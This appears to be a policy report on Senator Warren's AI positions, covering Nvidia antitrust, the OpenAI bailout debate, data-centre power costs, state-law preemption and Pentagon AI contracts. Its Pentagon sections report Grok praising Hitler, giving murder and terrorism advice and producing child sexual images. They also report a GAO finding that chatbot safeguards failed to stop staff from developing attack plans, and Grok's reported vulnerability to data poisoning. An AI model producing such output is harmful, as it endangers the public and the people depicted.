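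Warren and Blumenthal argued that Nvidia, with about 90% of the market for the processors used in AI, had removed a competitor whose chips used less energy. Groq could still license its designs to others, but the designs would lose value without the engineers who had been improving them. The Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA’s $20 Billion Groq Deal is Attempt* (2026) also cited a report that the deal ended talks in which OpenAI was considering Groq's chips, and that OpenAI then agreed to buy more from Nvidia. If the report is accurate, a large customer lost an alternative supplier, which is more direct evidence of harm than Warren had for the cloud partnerships.

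Nvidia calls the deal an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs and benefiting consumers. By March, Nvidia had announced a processor that used Groq's technology, so customers may benefit from a better chip, although they lose a supplier.

The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The investigation reportedly began soon after the deal was announced, so Warren's letters probably did not cause it. According to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, fines are possible but a forced reversal is unlikely. The article also reports that Nvidia used a similar structure with Poolside, an AI developer, paying $6 billion for a licence and hiring 109 people. Such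 a pattern could help investigators show that the structure was deliberate.

The FTC under Ferguson has come close to Warren's view of talent deals. In January 2026, before her February letter, Ferguson said the agency was examining whether companies used these deals to avoid merger review (Bloomberg, *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, 2026). In March, the agency's top antitrust official said the deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, 2026). Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June that the FTC had become better at spotting such deals before they closed but was still studying whether its legal tools were enough.

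Warren has since called for the government to break up Nvidia, according to *Elizabeth Warren Wants NVIDIA Broken Up Over What Exactly?* (Bolt, 2026). A breakup would go further than undoing the Groq deal and would require either a new law or a court ruling that Nvidia had broken existing law.

### A backstop for OpenAI

In early November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might backstop the company's borrowing by promising to cover the debts if OpenAI could not pay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea a day later, writing that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025).

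Warren was not satisfied, partly because OpenAI had asked the White House for other help, including tax credits, as FedScoop reported. In a letter to the White House that November, published by the Senate Banking Committee, she accepted that tax credits and loan guarantees could support important industries but objected to giving them to OpenAI, which had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three dollars for every dollar it made. On 28 January 2026, Warren (2026) asked Altman for assurances that OpenAI would not seek a bailout if its revenue fell short of its spending commitments, reportedly more than $1 trillion. She wanted answers by 13 February, according to *OpenAI Queried by Warren on Spending Plans, Bailout Requests* (Borter, 2026).

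Altman's denial is consistent with the request for tax credits, because a credit makes a data centre cheaper to build whether or not its owner survives, while a guarantee costs the public money only if the borrower fails. But no promise from Altman can settle Warren's underlying worry, which she also has about banks, that a future government might rescue OpenAI if its collapse would bring down its lenders and suppliers, whatever he said in 2025. Common Dreams quoted Altman as saying that the government "ends up as the insurer of last resort" when something gets big enough. He later said he meant catastrophic misuse of AI, such as a huge cyberattack, and not failed investments.

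### Data centres and electricity bills

In December 2025 Warren, Blumenthal and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wrote to seven data-centre companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, about rising household electricity bills. They argued that utilities were building power lines and other equipment for data centres and spreading the cost across all their customers. The companies say they cover their own costs. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres. In March several of the largest companies signed a White House pledge to pay for the power they need. The pledge is voluntary, and state regulators still decide how utilities divide most costs among customers.

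The evidence on prices is mixed. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states where electricity demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises. New customers help pay a grid's large fixed costs. But where power is scarce, extra demand raises the price for everyone. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, holds auctions to secure enough generating capacity. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of the 2025–26 auction to existing and expected data centres. The $9.3 billion is about $140 for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, although businesses pay part of it. Warren's argument is therefore much stronger for PJM's region than for the whole country.

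### State AI laws

Warren's opposition to preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject, also began with banking. In 2023 she led six other senators in criticising a federal bank regulator for blocking state consumer protections. In July 2025 she voted with the majority when the Senate decided, by 99 votes to 1, to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. By November Republicans were promoting a similar measure, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

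Supporters of a single national rule point out that developers usually sell the same model across the country, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for all the others. They add that small companies struggle most with the cost of following many different laws. But Congress has not passed a general AI law, and if it overrode state laws before passing one, it could leave nothing in their place.

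Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an attempted compromise by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. By October, many Democrats considered the plan unacceptable because of preemption, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026). The article also quotes the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who said there would be no national framework without preemption.

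The privacy group EPIC, which has contested every federal move to preempt state AI laws since December 2025, argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, but the Justice Department can ask a court to strike one down. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, so a preemption bill will need their support. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard is possible.

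### "Unlimited development"

At the Nvidia hearing on 3 December 2026, Warren went beyond chips and said, "We need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence." She promised to fight for this in the next Congress but named no bill or plan for doing so. The only bills she mentioned would restrict chip exports. Hashim and Irwin surveyed Democrats' competing AI proposals in October, and none of those they described was hers.

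Warren's words could cover very different policies. In November, Senator Mark Kelly called for independent examiners inside OpenAI and Anthropic after reports that employees there feared the companies' most powerful models could not be released safely. Bernie Sanders wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*).

Warren's record is closer to Kelly's position. On 2 November Warren (2026) wrote that existing laws already apply to the most advanced models and that Congress should add to them. She compared AI companies to firms that dump chemicals in water. In July she had urged the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, to use the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada to give regulators more access to information about AI models. The agreement currently requires companies to disclose such details only during an investigation.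 She wanted regulators to have key information even without one, according to Reuters' *Warren accuses AI firms of trying to curb oversight in trade accord* (2026). Bank supervisors already get key information from banks without opening an investigation.

A general AI bill would probably go to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Maria Cantwell of Washington is in line to chair. Cantwell has published her own framework, which calls for the government and independent experts to constantly oversee the most advanced models.

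## The Pentagon's AI contracts

Warren first criticized the Pentagon's AI purchasing for relying on too few companies. In December 2024 she warned that "all of our eggs are in one giant Silicon Valley basket", which she said raised costs and security risks, according to MeriTalk. Since then she has written more about how the military uses AI and who sets limits on that use.

Warren's argument about cost is that a military office that cannot easily switch suppliers has little bargaining power when it renews its contract. She makes the same argument about lock-in in cloud partnerships. The argument about security is that a breach, an outage or a dispute at one supplier can disrupt every unit that depends on it.

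### The bill with Eric Schmitt

Warren and Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act in December 2024 and again in May 2025. The bill would apply to cloud and AI companies that do at least $50 million of business a year with the Pentagon, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Schmitt Renew Bipartisan Fight for More Competition in Pentagon's AI* (2025). The Pentagon would have to award contracts to these companies competitively, keep exclusive rights to its data and make it easier for small companies to compete. It would also have to consider using several clouds, unless that was impractical or endangered national security. congress.wiki's *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025* adds that companies could not train commercial models on government data without express permission and would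 face penalties for breaking the rules.

The Pentagon had signed cloud contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, worth up to $9 billion in total. It could cite these as evidence that it already had competition, but an initial choice of four suppliers does not help an office that later finds its data stuck with one of them.

The idea had support in both parties. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced the bill in the House, and the White House had just told agencies to avoid lock-in and protect their data. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), Warren asked Michael Cadenazzi, the nominee for the Pentagon's top industrial policy job, about that guidance at a hearing in April 2025, and he said it seemed to make sense.

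The bill went to the Armed Services Committee, on which Warren sits, and had not advanced by March 2026. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The defence act of December 2025 included a narrower measure. It required the intelligence agencies' chief information officer to write model contract terms that encourage competition, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). There is no sign that the measure came from Warren's bill.

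### Grok and the $200 million contract

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with the AI developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the companies were to develop AI tools for national security work. By September the Pentagon had not disclosed any spending under the contracts, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned xAI*.

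The announcement came within a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on Musk's social network, X. On 10 September Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the xAI contract alone, calling it "uniquely troubling".

*Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025) lists Warren's complaints about Grok's output. Grok had got names and dates wrong when asked about historical events and natural disasters. It had also denied the Holocaust, repeated false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa and given advice on committing murder and terrorist attacks. Warren accepted that all chatbots make mistakes, but she thought Grok was worse because Musk had asked X users to help train it with "politically incorrect" facts, and some had replied with conspiracy theories.

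Grok is not the only chatbot that gives dangerous advice. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found that safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had also failed to stop GAO staff from developing detailed plans for terrorist attacks (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*).

Warren also questioned how xAI got the contract. A former Pentagon contracting official had said it "came out of nowhere" after other companies had been under consideration for months. *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025) adds that the Pentagon had reportedly not considered xAI before March 2025. Musk was then a government adviser leading DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team. Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with him,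 but she had no direct evidence that he had intervened. The timing could also be innocent, since xAI released Grok 3, its first model to rival the leading ones, only in February 2025.

Warren worried that Musk's companies might benefit from what he had learned at DOGE about the Pentagon and its contractors, and that xAI might use military data to train its models. She saw no sign that the contract prevented either, but she could not know because it was not public. The bill she wrote with Schmitt would forbid training on military data without authorisation, though xAI was new to defence work and might have fallen below the bill's $50 million threshold.

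Warren asked for answers by 24 September. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop only that the department replies directly to members of Congress who write to it, and xAI did not respond to the outlet's questions.

### Classified access

In February 2026 Axios reported that the Pentagon had agreed to use Grok in classified systems. Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth again on 15 March, relying heavily on a Wall Street Journal investigation. The newspaper reported that a classified National Security Agency review had found security problems in Grok that other models did not have. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, had also raised concerns.

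People who had reviewed Grok for the government told the Journal that it was unusually vulnerable to data poisoning, in which false or biased material corrupts the data a model relies on. The newspaper also reported that the Pentagon's head of responsible AI had written memos about Grok's safety and stepped down, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought.

Warren was quoting the newspaper rather than the agencies' reviews, which she asked Hegseth to summarise. The public therefore does not know how serious the NSA's findings were, or whether xAI fixed the problems before the military began using Grok on classified networks.

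Much of her other evidence concerned the consumer version. Hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations had appeared in Google's search results, but users had shared those chats through public links, which would not be possible on a classified network. Researchers had also estimated that Grok produced more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children. That is strong evidence that xAI's safeguards were poor, but it does little to show that a government version would leak military plans.

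Warren asked for the agreement and related communications. She also asked whether the Pentagon had tested Grok as it normally tests what it buys, whether Grok would go into critical operational systems and, if so, what would stop it from contributing to mistaken targeting. She set a deadline of 30 March.

### The break with Anthropic

By then Warren was also defending Anthropic, another of the four companies, against the Pentagon. Until early 2026 Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision.

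In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI contracts must allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he reportedly gave Anthropic three days to drop its two limits. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, excluding it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry in emergencies, to make it supply Claude. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Hegseth announced the label. He said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, which could have cut it off from Amazon and Google, its investors and cloud suppliers. The order that followed was narrower and gave contractors 180 days to stop using Anthropic's tools in their Pentagon work.

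Warren accused Trump and Hegseth of trying to "extort" an American company and called for Hegseth to testify, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Labeling American Company a Supply Chain Risk*. In a letter to Hegseth on 23 March, Warren (2026) argued that he could have ended the contract instead of labelling the company a supply chain risk. The label had previously applied to foreign adversaries' companies, such as Huawei. She also called his two threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger. The military reportedly kept using Claude to identify and prioritise targets in Iran after Hegseth announced the label.

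The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. This partly answers the charge of contradiction, because a valuable tool can still be risky to depend on if its maker may refuse to allow its use. In September 2026, two of three judges on a federal appeals court in Washington accepted a version of that argument. They found that the Pentagon had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law does not cover the kind of risk posed by a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions.

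Warren's charge of retaliation found more support in California, where District Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it. That ruling remains in effect, but it concerns a different law, so it does not undo the exclusion that the appeals court upheld. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court probably would.

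### "Any lawful use"

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the Anthropic label. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. He later admitted that the rush "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording that its models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance".

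In a second letter on 23 March, Warren told Altman that the word "intentionally" left a large gap. For example, the military might buy phone-location records to look for foreign agents and also get data on thousands of Americans. Because it did not set out to collect the Americans' data, it could call the collection incidental and then use AI to search the data. Warren asked Altman whether the contract allowed this.

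OpenAI's main safeguard is that its models run only in the cloud, where it says it can check that the Pentagon respects the contract's limits. It can enforce those limits only if it can tell when the military has broken them. Warren asked how much OpenAI's staff could see inside a classified system, and whether they could stop a use they objected to or would learn of it only afterwards.

Her broader objection is that the law allows a great deal. No US law bans lethal autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can change it, and Warren asked Hegseth whether he planned to. Defenders of the "any lawful use" standard can reply that Congress should fix gaps in the law and that private contracts are a poor substitute for legislation. Warren wants Congress to limit the use of supply chain labels against American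 companies, but her bill with Schmitt concerns how the Pentagon buys AI and would not restrict surveillance or weapons.

### Several suppliers

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then included xAI. The Pentagon said the agreements would prevent "vendor lock", a danger Warren had warned about in 2024.

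Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because the leading developer can change from month to month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that about 90% of the work had moved to other suppliers by September. A purchase that takes years could also leave troops with an obsolete model. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) quotes another official describing the department as moving at "wartime speed".

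Warren agrees with the Pentagon about having several suppliers, but objects to buying from them quickly and in secret. Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth on 6 July that he had still given Congress no details of the contracts beyond their "lawful operational use" terms. She requested the full text of all eight contracts and asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not publicly released a model. She also asked whether the military used AI to select targets and how it checked the results, and wanted answers by 20 July. In September, The Intercept published contract records on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that it had to sue to get (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

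Warren also suspected that the Pentagon was using the new suppliers to pressure Anthropic. This points to a conflict between her goals of more competition and stronger safeguards. Competition helps the Pentagon negotiate lower prices, but also weaker safeguards, because it can turn to another company when one insists on limits. Only a law binding the Pentagon itself would avoid that problem.

In September, three other Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations into reported AI failures. In one, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), a targeting system reportedly used outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, Iran. The senators relied on press reports and released no independent evidence of the failures.

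### Grok's military use in late 2026

The clearest public account of Grok in combat came from a court case in which the NAACP, a civil rights group, alleges that xAI is illegally polluting the air around its data centre near Memphis. In June the Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the case and submitted a sworn statement from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. Stanley wrote that Grok had helped US forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours (Fields, 2026, *Pentagon AI chief*). He also described the data centre as vital to missions including targeting.

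The statement partly answers Warren's March question about operational systems. But the government was trying to protect the data centre, so it had reason to stress Grok's importance. It is also unclear how much of the work Grok did. The war began on 28 February, only five days after the report that the Pentagon would use Grok in classified systems. The Washington Post also described Claude as central to the campaign.

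Grok has since become available for much more than combat planning. On 31 August the Pentagon added it and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, an internal service that already offered Google's Gemini. About 3 million military and civilian personnel have access to the service, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The GenAI.mil version of Grok can handle sensitive but unclassified information. Michael said in September that users of Maven, the military's main system for analysing intelligence and finding targets, had found Grok "way faster" than ChatGPT or Claude, but he gave no figures for its accuracy.
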